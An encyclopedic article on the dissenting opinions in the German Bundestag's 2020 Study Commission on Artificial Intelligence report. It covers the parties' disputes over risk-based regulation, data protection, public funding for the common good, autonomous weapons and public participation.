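# Dissenting opinions in the German Bundestag's 2020 report on artificial intelligence

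## The commission, its report and the rules for dissent

The Study Commission on Artificial Intelligence (Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz) was a temporary body of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament. From September 2018 to autumn 2020, its 38 members, 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts, studied how artificial intelligence (AI) was affecting the economy, the state and daily life, and what lawmakers should do about it. Their report of about 800 pages was published on 28 October 2020 as Bundestag document (Drucksache) 19/23700. It contains 71 dissenting opinions and 6 replies, according to Schröder and Röspel (2020), two commission members who compiled excerpts from it for trade unionists. In a dissenting opinion, or dissent (Sondervotum), members depart from the majority text or add to it under their own names. Other members can answer a dissent in a published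 reply (Replik).

Six parliamentary groups (Fraktionen) took part, each made up of the members of one party, or of the allied CDU and CSU, acting together in the Bundestag. The conservative CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats (SPD) governed in coalition. The right-wing AfD, the liberal FDP, the left-wing Die Linke and the Greens were in opposition. All six groups, including the two in government, dissented from some part of the report, as shown by their speeches of 5 November 2020 in the Bundestag's verbatim record, the *Stenografischer Bericht* (2020). Only Die Linke did not approve the report as a whole.

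### What a study commission is, and why the Bundestag wanted this one

In a plain-language guide, the Bundestag describes a study commission as a special working group and explains that some political subjects are very complicated. Such a commission recommends action but does not make laws. Constanze Kurz, a computer scientist who had sat on an earlier one, explained how it differs from other advisory bodies in a panel discussion the day after the AI commission's first sitting (Burchardt, Kurz and Ullrich, 2019, in *Künstliche Intelligenz*). Only parliament seeks its advice, and members of parliament and experts hold equal numbers of seats. The Digital Council at the chancellor's office and the Data Ethics Commission, which were then working on related questions, belonged to the government.

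A study commission therefore depends on others to act on its recommendations. The Greens made this point while the commission was still working, in a parliamentary question that precedes the Bundesregierung's *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*. They said the commission could achieve something only if the federal government took up its recommendations, examined them carefully and acted on them quickly where possible. The majority text and the dissents both reached the government and the Bundestag's committees as non-binding advice, though more members supported the majority text.

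The governing groups gave mainly economic reasons for setting up the commission. In a May 2018 resolution published by the CSU-Landesgruppe (2018), they called AI a driver of innovation in mobility, security and health and a decisive factor in competition between companies. They wanted Germany to take the lead. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion shared that aim but tied it to European values. It also mentioned public uncertainty and thought information was the best way to counter it. Both concerns appear in the commission's full name, which includes the words "Social Responsibility and Economic, Social and Ecological Potential".

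The Bundestag established the commission in June 2018. According to the report's official English summary (Bundestag, 2020), the commission was to examine AI and its societal, economic and ecological impacts and jointly develop recommendations for lawmakers. The word "jointly" mattered later, when members argued over how freely they should dissent.

### Seats, experts and majorities

Each parliamentary group nominated its own experts, roughly in proportion to its size. *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), a Bundestag document dated 12 June 2020, lists seven experts for the CDU/CSU, four for the SPD and two for each of the other four groups. The SPD group nominated the robotics researcher Sami Haddadin, Lothar Schröder of the trade union ver.di, Lena-Sophie Müller of the digital-society network D21 and the lawyer Jan Kuhlen of D64, an association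 for digital progress.

Much of the work took place in six project groups, subgroups that each wrote their own part of the report. Every parliamentary group chaired one:

| Project group | Chair | Parliamentary group |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Ronja Kemmer | CDU/CSU |
| State | Anke Domscheit-Berg | Die Linke |
| Health | Anna Christmann | Greens |
| Work, education and research | René Röspel | SPD |
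| Mobility | Daniela Kluckert | FDP |
| Media | Joana Cotar | AfD |

The parliamentary groups shared the chairs equally but held different numbers of seats. Not counting deputy members, the Bundestag list shows thirteen seats in every project group: five for the CDU/CSU, three for the SPD, two for the AfD and one each for the FDP, Die Linke and the Greens. The coalition held eight of the thirteen and could carry any text if it voted together, but the CDU/CSU could not do so alone. When the SPD sided with the opposition, the CDU/CSU was in the minority, which is probably part of the reason a governing group wrote dissents.

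### Two years of work

The first sitting was broadcast on parliamentary television, but members disagreed from the start about whether later ones should also be public. According to Burchardt and colleagues, the Greens wanted every sitting to be open. Aljoscha Burchardt, a computational linguist nominated by the FDP, disagreed. He argued that politicians sometimes had to reveal their positions and that a scientist should be able to speak without his boss watching. The dispute was still going on two years later, when Petra Sitte of Die Linke told the Bundestag that the majority had put off involving the public for at least a year and a half and had let people in only once there were results. Christmann of the Greens also thought that online participation had come much too late, and Mario Brandenburg of the FDP wished there had been more of it.

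According to the Bundestag's milder account, the commission published the experts' presentations and a summary at the end of each project group's phase, and opened an online platform for citizens in spring 2020. The platform therefore opened well into the second half of the commission's work, which gives some support to Sitte's complaint about timing. The commission then moved its meetings to video because of the pandemic. It also dropped its planned focus groups and a trip to Russia and Finland.

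Relations within the commission were not always good. Partway through the commission's work, the SPD parliamentary group publicly complained of "political games" and indiscretions. It also said that some members had not always understood that their task was to show how AI could bring more opportunities than risks. That is a contestable reading of the brief, which asked the commission to examine AI's impacts and did not prescribe the result.

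Schröder and Röspel count 94 meetings of the commission and its project groups. The report opens with a summary and an account of the mandate and working methods. The general report (Mantelbericht) follows and covers questions that cut across fields, such as data, discrimination, risk, law, ethics, sustainability and research. The reports of the six project groups come after it. In his speech to the Bundestag, Brandenburg put the number of proposals at over 230. Stefan Sauer of the CDU/CSU, the commission's deputy chair, said that the members had drafted about 500 of the 800 pages themselves and that the dissents filled over 90. The 71 dissents therefore average a little more than a page each.

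### How a dissent came about

The Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2019), an interim paper of the project group on the economy, records in a footnote that "a minority" wanted support only for AI that serves the common good. The footnote does not name the members of this minority, whereas dissents in the final report listed their signatories.

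Three footnotes in the Bundestag's official summary list everyone who signed three of the dissents. Eight members of parliament from the CDU/CSU and six experts signed one on the chapter about data. The same eight members and four experts signed another on the chapter about people and society. Two members of Die Linke, Sitte and Jessica Tatti, signed the third, on business and work, together with the expert Florian Butollo.

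Members of parliament and experts signed dissents together, but experts could evidently decline to follow the group that had nominated them. Tina Klüwer, a CDU/CSU nominee, signed neither of that group's dissents, and Katharina Zweig, the second expert from Die Linke, did not join Butollo. The clearest example is the dissent on people and society, which was aimed partly at the recommendations of the project group on media. Three CDU/CSU experts sat in that project group (Klüwer, Alexander Filipović and Jörg Müller-Lietzkow), and none of them signed. They may have been unwilling to disown recommendations they had helped to write.

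The three footnotes do not show whether an expert could dissent alone or against that group, because members of parliament signed each time. Burchardt and colleagues report Kurz's remark that experts are formally independent, which suggests that an expert could. Burchardt stressed on the same panel that he belonged to no party and answered only to himself. In practice, experts often influenced dissents through the parliamentary groups. Elvan Korkmaz-Emre of the SPD, speaking in the Bundestag, thanked Kuhlen and his association D64 for her group's dissent on regulation, which means that an organisation outside parliament also contributed to it.

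The dissents are printed in the same document as the majority text, and each of the three named in the summary addresses particular chapters. The one on data, for instance, concerns both the summary's first chapter and the legal recommendations in the general report. The FDP and the SPD both dissented on regulation, from opposite sides. The figure of 71 therefore counts documents and is a poor measure of how many separate disputes there were. Some dissents may also have contradicted little. Peter Felser of the AfD called his group's contributions "additional votes" (Zusatzvoten), a term that fits a supplement at least as well as an objection.

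On one question, the majority text also records the disagreement. The Data Ethics Commission had recommended sorting AI systems in advance into risk classes, graded by possible harm and with fixed duties for each. According to the Bundestag summary, this was controversial among the Bundestag commission's members. There were only six replies to the 71 dissents, so most objections probably went without a printed answer.

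Members disagreed about what dissenting opinions were for. Brandenburg told the Bundestag that the FDP had used them sparingly, because it made no sense to look for a compromise for two years and then write a treatise on how one would have done everything better. Sauer thought that 90 pages of dissents failed to do justice to the effort of reaching agreement, and he blamed Die Linke and the AfD for much of the length. Jan Korte of Die Linke interjected that stating one's own opinion was part of the job. Sauer's own group had also dissented, which weakens his complaint.

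### The final vote

The parliamentary groups voted on the report in the commission. The plenary debated it for an hour on 5 November 2020 but had no motion to vote on, and Wolfgang Schäuble, the president of the Bundestag, closed the item by declaring that the house had taken note of the report. Most of what is known about the commission's vote comes from the speeches in that debate. Die Linke abstained. Several speakers from other groups criticised it for this, and its own members confirmed the abstention from their seats. Felser said that the AfD had approved the report, and Brandenburg said that the FDP supported it. The speakers for the CDU/CSU, the SPD and the Greens praised it, and nobody named another group that had withheld its support.

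Sauer's remark that the commission had "lost" both the AfD and Die Linke seems to point the other way. He cannot have meant the AfD's vote, because Kluckert of the FDP, a critic of the AfD, also said that it supported the report. She complained instead that the AfD had not written a line in the project group she chaired. Marc Jongen of the AfD responded from the floor that this was unbelievable.

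Sitte did not explain the abstention in her speech. She criticised the late involvement of the public and said that the majorities had in the end followed the logic of national economic competition. Hansjörg Durz of the CDU/CSU said it was perfectly in order for Die Linke to dissent in many places, but he could not understand why it did not then approve the report as a whole. His distinction describes the rules rather well. Earlier in the debate, when Sauer complained about the abstention and the dissents, Tatti called out that her group did not have to agree with the others everywhere.

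A group could therefore vote for the 800-page report because it agreed with most of it, and still sign an objection to a single chapter. Schröder, the trade unionist nominated by the SPD, compared the report with 21 demands of the union ver.di in a table printed at the front of Schröder and Röspel's selection. He judged that the commission had met 15 of them, partly met 4 and left out 2, a state-funded scheme for part-time training and protection for whistleblowers. His count is partisan and the demands are broadly worded, but it makes the yes votes easier to understand. Felser gave a less flattering explanation, calling the report the lowest common denominator of all the groups.

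### The assumption about AI's future abilities

The members avoided a formal definition of AI, a term that several of them found awkward and emotionally charged, and settled for a description. Underlying their disputes was the judgement that no existing AI system came anywhere near human abilities, which they stated on page 50 of the report in a passage that Schröder and Röspel reprint. They added that scientists disagreed about how near such systems could ever come, and that such a development was very unlikely in the short or medium term.

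The members therefore decided to concentrate on "weak" AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks, and only on those already in use or realistic within the next few years. They narrowed the subject further to learning systems, in which people set the starting configuration and the system then trains on data and keeps adjusting how it works. Throughout the report, "AI system" means a learning system in this sense.

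The choice suited Germany in 2020. Only 6 percent of companies used AI that year, according to the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020), and the recommendations deal with uses such as recommendation systems on media platforms, software in personnel departments and automated administrative decisions. The members did not say how many years they meant by "medium term", but the project groups on the economy and on work both drew up pictures of 2030, which gives some idea of how far ahead they were looking.

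There is no sign that any dissent contested the assumption. The Bundestag summary names the signatories of three dissents, which concern data, work and media. No speaker questioned the assumption in the plenary debate either. Brandenburg insisted that AI was still a tool, despite how Hollywood portrayed it. Sitte preferred the term "machine learning". Jongen went furthest and called AI "fate", but the dangers he described were the loss of millions of jobs and state surveillance, both of which he expected from the kind of systems the commission had studied. The report contains 68 other dissents, so this is not proof. Still, a group that expected machines with human abilities within a few years would have had good reason to say so in the debate, and none did.

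## Regulation and data: the FDP and CDU/CSU dissents

Most members of the commission agreed that lawmakers should regulate some uses of AI and leave others alone. On page 64 of the report, which Schröder and Röspel reprint, the majority recommended that Germany press for a single EU strategy on the risks of AI. The instruments they had in mind included certification, approval procedures and voluntary commitments by companies. They wanted to limit requirements to high-risk applications and warned against treating all AI systems as suspect. Transparency requirements were to depend on how critical a system was in its particular use.

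Both governing groups could accept this wording. The CDU/CSU could point to the warning against general suspicion, and the SPD could point to the approval procedures. The members disagreed about how many levels of risk the law should distinguish and what a company would have to do before selling a system, and they did not settle either question.

### Two groups or five levels

The majority wanted the EU strategy to build on the White Paper on AI that the European Commission had published in February 2020. The White Paper proposed binding requirements only for high-risk uses. A use counted as high-risk if it was in a sector where serious risks were likely, such as health care or transport, and was itself likely to create such risks. Software that schedules hospital appointments would normally meet only the first condition. The Commission made a few exceptions. For example, software for recruiting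 staff would always count as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Providers of other AI systems could apply for a voluntary label.

In October 2019, the Data Ethics Commission had proposed a finer scale of five levels, based on how likely and how severe the harm would be.

| Level | Potential for harm | Proposed measures |
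|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or very little | No special duties |
| 2 | Some | Transparency duties, a published risk assessment, audits |
| 3 | Regular or considerable | In addition, approval before use |
| 4 | Serious | In addition, continuous supervision, for example through a live connection to the authority |
| 5 | Unacceptable | Complete or partial ban |

With only two groups, a single boundary determines whether a system has all of the new duties or none. With five levels, the duties increase in smaller steps, but companies and authorities have four boundaries to argue about.

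The commission's members were less opposed to risk classes than the dispute suggests. The project group on the state wanted authorities to classify the risk of every machine-learning system they used. The project group on work thought companies could use a model like the Data Ethics Commission's as a guide, provided they also examined the benefits of each system. The members were probably divided over a binding scheme for private companies.

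### The FDP's case against rules in advance

The FDP objected to ex ante regulation, meaning requirements a provider must meet before selling or using a system. It argued that few people had used AI enough to judge it, and that a country lagging in a technology should not demand limits on how fast others develop it.

Some evidence supports the claim about experience. The project group on work reported in the study commission's *Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020) that 6 percent of German companies used AI in 2020 and only another 22 percent reported tests or similar steps. The project group on the economy cited a study for the economics ministry in which 75 percent of companies considered AI irrelevant to them.

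However, companies' adoption of AI was a poor measure of how many people had dealt with it. Sauer of the CDU/CSU told the Bundestag that many citizens already used speech recognition, translation and navigation without knowing that AI was involved. Someone whose loan application a program has rejected also has a reasonable interest in the rules, even if they have never operated one. And inexperience can support the opposite conclusion, because not knowing how a system will behave is a reason to test it before it affects people.

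Korkmaz-Emre of the SPD also warned against hasty regulation, but she drew a more cautious conclusion from the same lack of experience. She wanted lawmakers to work out the right requirements gradually, starting with a duty to disclose any use of an algorithmic system. They could then use evidence to set standards, for example for robustness and accuracy. Like the FDP, the SPD wanted to learn from practice, but it did not expect the necessary information to appear without a legal duty. This seems the stronger position, since companies have little reason to publish their own systems' mistakes.

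The comparison with a speed limit is weaker than it sounds, because a speed limit applies to everyone on the road, and EU rules would likewise apply to American and Chinese companies selling in the EU. The FDP could reply that a large foreign company can pay for lawyers and tests more easily than a German start-up can. Its broader worry, that Germany would write rules for a technology it could not produce, also appears in the majority text, where the project group on the economy warned that a pioneer in ethics had poor prospects without technical ability, robust infrastructure and business models that could grow.

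Kluckert, who spoke for the FDP in the same debate, complained that politicians often used ethical questions as an excuse for being slow to decide. She proposed that every federal ministry choose ten AI applications, put them out to tender and introduce them. The FDP-Fraktion's *Technologische Mündigkeit gewährleisten* (2021), a motion from that April, rests on the similar idea that people have to learn to handle new technology with confidence. In 2025 the group's leader, Christian Dürr, complained in an FDP statement that Europe had acted before the business models existed.

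Kluckert's plan would have given the state experience with AI, but it would still have involved risk classes. Many of the ministries' applications would have been learning systems, and the project group on the state wanted every learning system classified by risk.

The position of the project group on mobility, which Kluckert chaired, is a further difficulty for the FDP. The group asked lawmakers for a clear, innovation-friendly framework and wanted to minimize the need for court rulings after the event. The project group on work listed missing, unclear or inconsistent regulation among the things that could slow or even prevent the use of AI. A lack of rules in advance can therefore deter companies too. The FDP could answer that clear liability rules would give companies certainty without any approval procedure. That is a reasonable answer for self-driving cars, because the main question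 after an accident is who pays.

Brandenburg had defended the FDP's small number of dissents by pointing to the long search for compromise. Kluckert valued the compromises for a more tactical reason, as a base from which to demand more. The majority had also already limited requirements to high-risk uses, so the FDP had less to object to than its criticism of regulation might suggest.

### The SPD's proposal for an inspection body

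The SPD wanted an "Algorithmen-TÜV", an inspection body for algorithms named after the associations that check whether cars in Germany are roadworthy. Hoffmann (2020) explained in *Nicht besonders clever*, an article for the weekly newspaper *Jungle World*, that the aim was to stop software from discriminating against people, for example when assessing their creditworthiness or job applications. The commission's members could not agree on the proposal.

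The expert Jan Kuhlen contributed to the SPD's dissent on regulation. According to Korkmaz-Emre, its central demand was that lawmakers consider an application's risk to individuals and society before defining the requirements. Her example was an AI system that analyses an MRI scan, where it may be impossible to trace why the system produced its result. A patient or loan applicant can hardly check such a system alone, but an inspector can run it on thousands of cases and look for patterns.

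Röspel, also of the SPD, based his support for graded risk management on the precautionary principle, the idea that lawmakers should act against a possible serious harm before they have proof of it. The FDP's demand for more experience directly conflicts with this principle.

An inspection body also faced practical objections. The project group on mobility described the verification and validation of AI systems (checking that they meet their specification and work as intended) as almost unresearched. Inspectors need recognised tests, and in 2020 there were few. Learning systems can also change after approval, and the project group on work concluded that a single test before sale was not enough. Repeated inspections, as with cars, would deal with this but cost more.

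The members did agree on some milder measures. The project group on the economy considered a voluntary quality seal promising and suggested an international classification for AI products, similar to the energy label on a refrigerator. The project group on work proposed that a specialist body could issue recommendations or certificates for workplace software. Hoffmann judged that none of the project groups had developed concrete measures. That is too harsh, given the demand for risk classification in public authorities, but a body that issues recommendations has much less power than one that can keep a faulty system off the market.

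### Do context of use and risk classes exclude each other?

The CDU/CSU preferred to regulate AI by context of use and opposed a finely graded system of risk classes. Sauer told the Bundestag that lawmakers should look at specific applications and what AI does in each. He feared that too much regulation would weaken competitiveness and innovation.

The argument for this approach is that the same technique can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. Image recognition, for example, can sort holiday photographs or look for tumours. The law already differs by field. The majority text lists the EU regulation on medical devices, road traffic law, equal treatment law and data protection law among the rules that apply to AI. A general AI law could duplicate or contradict them.

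But supporters of risk classes also start from how a system is used. Korkmaz-Emre compared Instagram filters with autonomous weapons, which are two uses rather than two techniques. The European Commission's White Paper combined sector and use. The majority tied transparency to a system's criticality "in the respective application" (p. 64), so criticality depended on context. Similarly, medical device law covers a single field and sorts the products within it into risk classes.

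The two approaches are therefore compatible, and the remaining dispute is narrower and more practical. Under separate laws for each field, specialists can write precise rules, but some harmful uses may not be covered by any law, and lawmakers may treat similar risks differently. A general law with risk classes closes such gaps, but its duties are vaguer. Die Linke also wanted stricter rules at higher risk, so the CDU/CSU was arguing against both its coalition partner and part of the opposition.

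The CDU/CSU also accepted some duties imposed in advance. Durz demanded that publishers label articles written by software, such as reports on sport, weather or traffic. This ex ante duty covers one context and applies even though a wrong football score does little damage. The CDU/CSU objected more to a general scheme than to binding AI providers before anything goes wrong.

### An illustration: software that ranks job applicants

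This example is invented, but the commission discussed such software. A company receives 200 applications for a job. A program trained on the company's earlier hiring decisions ranks them, and the personnel department reads only the top 20. Because the company mostly hired men in the past, the program gives women slightly lower scores.

The project group on work thought such software could make a workforce more diverse, but could also discriminate against groups if the data were unbalanced or the model unsuitable. According to figures in the report, 53 percent of working people would accept autonomous decisions by a computer in spell-checking, but only 6 percent would accept them in the preselection of job applicants.

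**Duties by risk class.** Under the European Commission's 2020 proposal, the program would count as high-risk because it is used to recruit staff. The provider would have to examine the training data, keep records and test the program's accuracy before selling it. Under the German five-level scale, an authority might also have to approve it. A test comparing men and women with equal qualifications would probably reveal the lower scores before the program ranked any real applicants. But a provider whose program treats everyone fairly would have to pay for the same tests. The tests also find only the biases that testers look for, so a program could pass a test for sex discrimination and still put older applicants at a disadvantage.

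**Rules by context of use.** Lawmakers could write rules for hiring alone. Germany's General Equal Treatment Act already prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, age, ethnic origin and disability. A works council, the elected body that represents a company's staff, has a say in technology that monitors employees. New rules could require a person to read a sample of the rejected applications, which would make no sense for a program that ranks films or spare parts. The result here is close to that of the risk-class approach, because the program is high-risk due to its use in hiring. But a bank that used similar software to rank borrowers could avoid new duties until lawmakers wrote separate rules for lending.

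If the law relied on liability after harm, the company could start using the program at once. A woman ranked 60th would receive an ordinary rejection. To claim compensation, she would have to learn that software had ranked her, suspect that it had disadvantaged her and find enough evidence to persuade a court. Under the Equal Treatment Act she normally has two months to make her claim. If she would not have got the job even without discrimination, the act caps her compensation at three months' salary. The advantages are that providers of harmless programs face no extra costs and judges rule on real cases rather than hypothetical ones.

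Liability works much better for a car crash than for this program. An injured driver knows about the injury, but a rejected applicant sees only one letter, not the pattern across all 200 applications. If few people can discover the harm, few will sue, and the company has little reason to prevent it. Korkmaz-Emre's proposed duty to disclose the use of algorithms would help, but it is itself a light form of ex ante regulation. Even a system that relies on courts would therefore need some such regulation to work in hiring.

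### From collecting little data to handling it carefully

The CDU/CSU's dissent on data, which six experts also signed, concerned rules that limit in advance what data organisations may collect. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the principle of purpose limitation requires anyone who collects personal data to state a specific purpose and not to use the data later in a way incompatible with it. The principle of data minimisation restricts collection to what is necessary for that purpose.

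The CDU/CSU wanted to move from collecting as little data as possible to handling data carefully, an approach that its parliamentary group's *Positionspapier zur Datenstrategie* (May 2020) calls "Datensorgfalt". The group wanted to get the greatest economic and social benefit from data while respecting the legitimate interests of individuals, researchers and companies. It favoured data pools, in which several organisations combine their data, and data trustees, intermediaries that manage access on behalf of others.

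The argument for this change is that learning systems need many examples, and developers often cannot tell beforehand which data will prove useful. Data that a hospital gathered for billing might later help to detect a disease, but not if the hospital never recorded them or may not reuse them. On this view, the law should focus on misuse and restrict collection less.

Korkmaz-Emre answered that the GDPR "does not protect data" but people. She said she had been astonished to read several dissents whose supporters wanted to delete purpose limitation or data minimisation. She did not name the groups, though her description fits the CDU/CSU's position on minimisation. The main argument on her side is that nobody can misuse data that were never collected. Once data are collected, careful handling depends on everyone who ever holds them. An employee may leak them, or a new owner may want to use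 them differently.

The majority agreed with her on the principle. They recommended preserving the GDPR's balance between data protection and innovation, and using codes of conduct and certification to clear up legal uncertainty about AI. Mohrs of the SPD supported test spaces in which companies could try out AI more freely, but insisted on a clear purpose limitation there too.

The CDU/CSU may have overestimated how much data minimisation holds AI back. The principle sets no fixed limit, so a developer who needs a million scans to train a reliable system can argue that a million are necessary, provided there is a legal basis for using them. Purpose limitation is usually the greater obstacle, because it restricts the reuse of old data. Neither principle covers truly anonymous data or machine readings unrelated to a person, and German industry has plenty of those. The Bundestag could not have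 abolished either principle, because the GDPR is EU law. It could at most ask the government to seek changes in Brussels.

Lawmakers could remove two of the obstacles to using data without changing data minimisation rules. The majority text explains that companies often failed to pool their data because they feared breaking competition law. In health research, the project group counted 16 state data protection acts and 16 state hospital acts, in addition to federal rules, and called for harmonisation on the basis of the GDPR.

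The project group on health also proposed a way to obtain more data without giving up individual control. Patients could voluntarily release their data for research, decide how much to release and withdraw permission later. Independent offices would remove or replace names before researchers received the data. Andreas Steier, a CDU member of the project group, included this among the important recommendations in his summary, *Enquete-Kommission KI veröffentlicht Ergebnisse*. He added that people's acceptance of AI in health care was high but that protecting their data was an enormously important condition.

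The proposal leaves some privacy problems unsolved. A patient who releases genetic data also reveals something about relatives who were never asked. Researchers who combine many kinds of health data may also be able to identify someone even without a name. The majority therefore suggested examining whether to make it a crime to deliberately identify people in anonymised data. This is close to what the CDU/CSU meant by careful handling, since it would punish misuse without restricting collection.

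Data pools and trustees also depend on voluntary sharing. The companies with the most data have the least reason to share it, because it gives them an advantage over competitors. Durz acknowledged this in the Bundestag. He called for giving researchers access to social networks' data and defended a reform of competition law aimed at the largest technology companies. The CDU/CSU was willing to go beyond voluntary sharing for those companies.

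## Common good, platforms and digital dependence: Die Linke, the Greens and the AfD

Die Linke, the Greens and the AfD were more concerned with who controls AI and who profits from it than the CDU/CSU and the FDP, which worried mainly that new rules would hold German companies back. They set out their objections in the Bundestag's debate of 5 November 2020, but the speakers did not always separate their dissents from their general views. Anna Christmann of the Greens said her group had used a dissent to call for rules on social media. Petra Sitte of Die Linke and Peter Felser of the AfD listed their groups' main concerns without linking any of them to a particular dissent.

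### Public money for the common good

Sitte complained that her group had repeatedly had to press for a balance between the common good and economic interests. She said the majority had ultimately followed "Standortlogik", the logic of making one's own country a strong location for business. In a press release that Hoffmann quotes, she gave this as her reason for abstaining. She criticised the lack of proposals for basing AI on a different European idea of social and democratic values, and objected that the commission had defined Germany's development only in competition with the United States and China.

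The "only" in Sitte's criticism is too strong, because the project group on the economy named better lives, social cohesion and participation as its goals in its interim paper for the Bundestag. It wanted AI policy to follow Germany's sustainability strategy and proposed "moonshots", very ambitious projects that would benefit society. On funding, though, the group compared Germany with its rivals. It considered the 3 billion euros planned up to 2025 comparatively little, given that the Chinese city of Tianjin planned to spend 12.8 billion and Alibaba up to 16 billion. Sitte's criticism fits this argument for more funding quite well.

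Most members of the group wanted the state to invest much more in AI, especially in start-ups, applied research and infrastructure. The unnamed minority replied that only AI that served the common good deserved support. Die Linke very probably belonged to this minority. The demand matches Sitte's, and Die Linke's representatives in the group, Jessica Tatti and the expert Florian Butollo, later joined her in signing the dissent on business and work. Others may have agreed with them, because the members identified parliamentary groups when a disagreement followed party lines. Another footnote in the same paper names the SPD and the Greens as the groups that did not consider data protection an obstacle.

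The report's official summary names only one of the three groups' six experts, Butollo, as having signed a dissent. According to the Bundestag list of members, the others were Katharina Zweig for Die Linke, Stefan Heumann and Hannah Bast for the Greens, and Knut Löschke and Boris Hollas for the AfD. They may have signed some of the other 68 dissents.

The members of the economy group also disagreed about whether AI systems were a value-neutral "empty shell". Sitte thought they were not, because people pursue interests when they program and use AI, and one-sided data lead to questionable results. Much of the funding dispute depends on this disagreement. If the technology is neutral, the state can pay for research and deal with harmful uses later, but in Sitte's view, a government that funds a system also supports the aims built into it.

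But the minority's criterion is hard to apply to basic research. A better method of forecasting demand could help a hospital plan its beds or a retailer cut its staff's shifts, and the researchers may not know which will come first. The criterion works better for finished applications. *Big Tech kontra Gemeinwohl*, by Butollo and Görnemann, later gave a more concrete idea of what the state could fund. It recommended language models and platforms under public-service control, along with broad access to data, computing power and open-source AI.

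Someone also has to decide what the common good is. Marc Jongen of the AfD quoted the report's principle that AI applications should primarily serve people's well-being and dignity and benefit society. His group supported it, but he warned that governments could cite such benefits to justify surveillance. He gave the examples of China's social credit system and a CDU politician in Bremen who wanted to make the German coronavirus warning app compulsory, with fines for those who refused. Michael Grosse-Brömer of the CDU/CSU called the comparison crazy. A compulsory health app is far from a system that rates citizens' general behaviour. But Jongen had a point about definitions that also applies to Die Linke's criterion, because whoever defines the common good would decide which research receives money.

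### Schröder's 21 demands

Lothar Schröder's comparison of the report with the demands of the trade union ver.di seems to contradict Sitte. He had followed much of the same discussion as her colleagues. Sitte named the project groups on work and on the economy as the ones with the greatest potential for conflict, and Schröder, Tatti and Butollo belonged to both. Yet Schröder found that the commission had met 15 of 21 demands. Some of his verdicts, from the table in Schröder and Röspel, are these:

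| Demand | Schröder's verdict |
|---|---|
| A ban on autonomous weapons | Met |
| More new jobs than AI eliminates | Met |
| Machines must never give people orders | Met |
| A binding check for dangers before AI is used | Met |
| A fair distribution of work | Partly met |
| Stronger social insurance, with contributions from platform operators | Partly met |
| A legal right to lifelong training | Partly met |
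| A special data protection law for employees | Partly met |
| State-funded part-time training | Not met |
| Encouragement and protection for whistleblowers | Not met |

Several of the demands Schröder counted as met are aims, such as that AI should create more jobs than it eliminates, which a commission can endorse but cannot bring about. Most of the six demands he did not count as fully met would give employees a new legal right or cost the state or companies money. The members therefore seem to have agreed more easily on what AI should achieve than on who should pay for it, which is close to Sitte's complaint. The binding check for dangers is more than an aim, but Schröder was generous to count it as met, since the majority wanted to limit requirements to high-risk applications.

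Daniela Kluckert of the FDP criticised Die Linke for rejecting the compromise even though the other groups had adopted many of its demands. Die Linke evidently valued parts of the report, since it complained in a 2023 Bundestag motion that the government had not applied the recommendations for the public sector.

### Autonomous weapons

Sitte wanted stricter rules for greater risks and thought the commission should have worked on this more intensively. Her clearest example was its recommendation on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The commission had used the word "Ächtung" (proscription), which she considered far too vague, though usual in international negotiations. She wanted the commission to demand an immediate ban from the federal government and make that the starting point for talks. Some of the Greens joined in the applause. Schröder, however, had counted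 the union's demand for a ban as met.

Both readings are possible, because the German verb "ächten" can mean to outlaw something by treaty or merely to condemn it. The governing parties had used it in their coalition agreement, which rejected autonomous weapons beyond human control and promised to work to proscribe them worldwide. FIfF, an association of computer professionals that campaigns for peace, quoted this promise in 2020. It also backed the demands of a working group against armed drones, to which it and ten other organisations belonged. The group used the same word for lethal autonomous weapons and called for an end to the development of a European military drone. So the word was not just a way for governments to avoid a ban. Even Tatti, after moving from Die Linke to the BSW, signed a parliamentary question by Al-Dailami, Nastić and colleagues titled *Zur internationalen Ächtung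 autonomer Waffensysteme*.

Sitte had a good tactical argument, since a government that enters negotiations with a vague aim may come out with a declaration that binds nobody. Germany could also give up such weapons without waiting for other countries. But a clearer demand does not remove the main difficulties with a worldwide ban, which are getting the countries that develop these weapons to agree and defining what the ban covers. Definition is difficult because many weapons already carry out some steps automatically. The Bundestag's *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020), a technology assessment dated a week before the commission's report, has a section on different definitions and distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous systems. More than five years later, negotiators at the United Nations were still discussing the definition and the need for strict bans, as AfD members noted in a question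 printed in the Bundestag's *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026).

### Too late to influence the report

Sitte complained that the commission had kept the public out for a year and a half. She argued that AI would change society and raised both hopes and fears, so interested citizens should have a say in the conclusions. By the time the public could send in ideas online, the economy group had already finished its main work. The group met from February to September 2019 and then wrote its part of the report. In its December 2019 paper, it still planned to ask the public for moonshot ideas, but the commission did not open its online platform until spring 2020.

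Mario Brandenburg of the FDP applauded Sitte's criticism but made a different one. He blamed the resolution that had set up the commission for leading its members to write for parliament rather than the public. He joked that they had discussed high technology for two years and produced 800 pages of paper that an AI could not even read. Stefan Sauer of the CDU/CSU disagreed. He thought the report was well written and also meant for the general public, who could start with the summaries. This partly answers Brandenburg's complaint but not Sitte's, because a good summary does not let readers change the recommendations.

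The majority had no reason to fear an earlier consultation. Christmann reported that online participants saw benefits from AI especially in medicine, the field in which the commission's chair, Daniela Kolbe of the SPD, thought the members had agreed most.

### The Greens' dissent on social media

Christmann warned that AI could determine who saw which information or disinformation, and in what form. She cited the United States, where officials were still counting the votes in the presidential election, as an example of how fragile democracy could be. The Greens had therefore demanded clear rules in a dissent, but she did not describe the rules in her speech.

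The majority of the project group on media had already recommended giving journalists, researchers and market regulators access to the data of large platforms. It had also recommended a mandatory limit on the personal data that campaigns may use for political microtargeting, which is advertising tailored to small groups of people. In its September 2020 summary for the Bundestag, the group explained that platforms select content they expect to make users react and stay longer. A new media treaty between the German states was about to require search engines and social networks to disclose how they select and present content.

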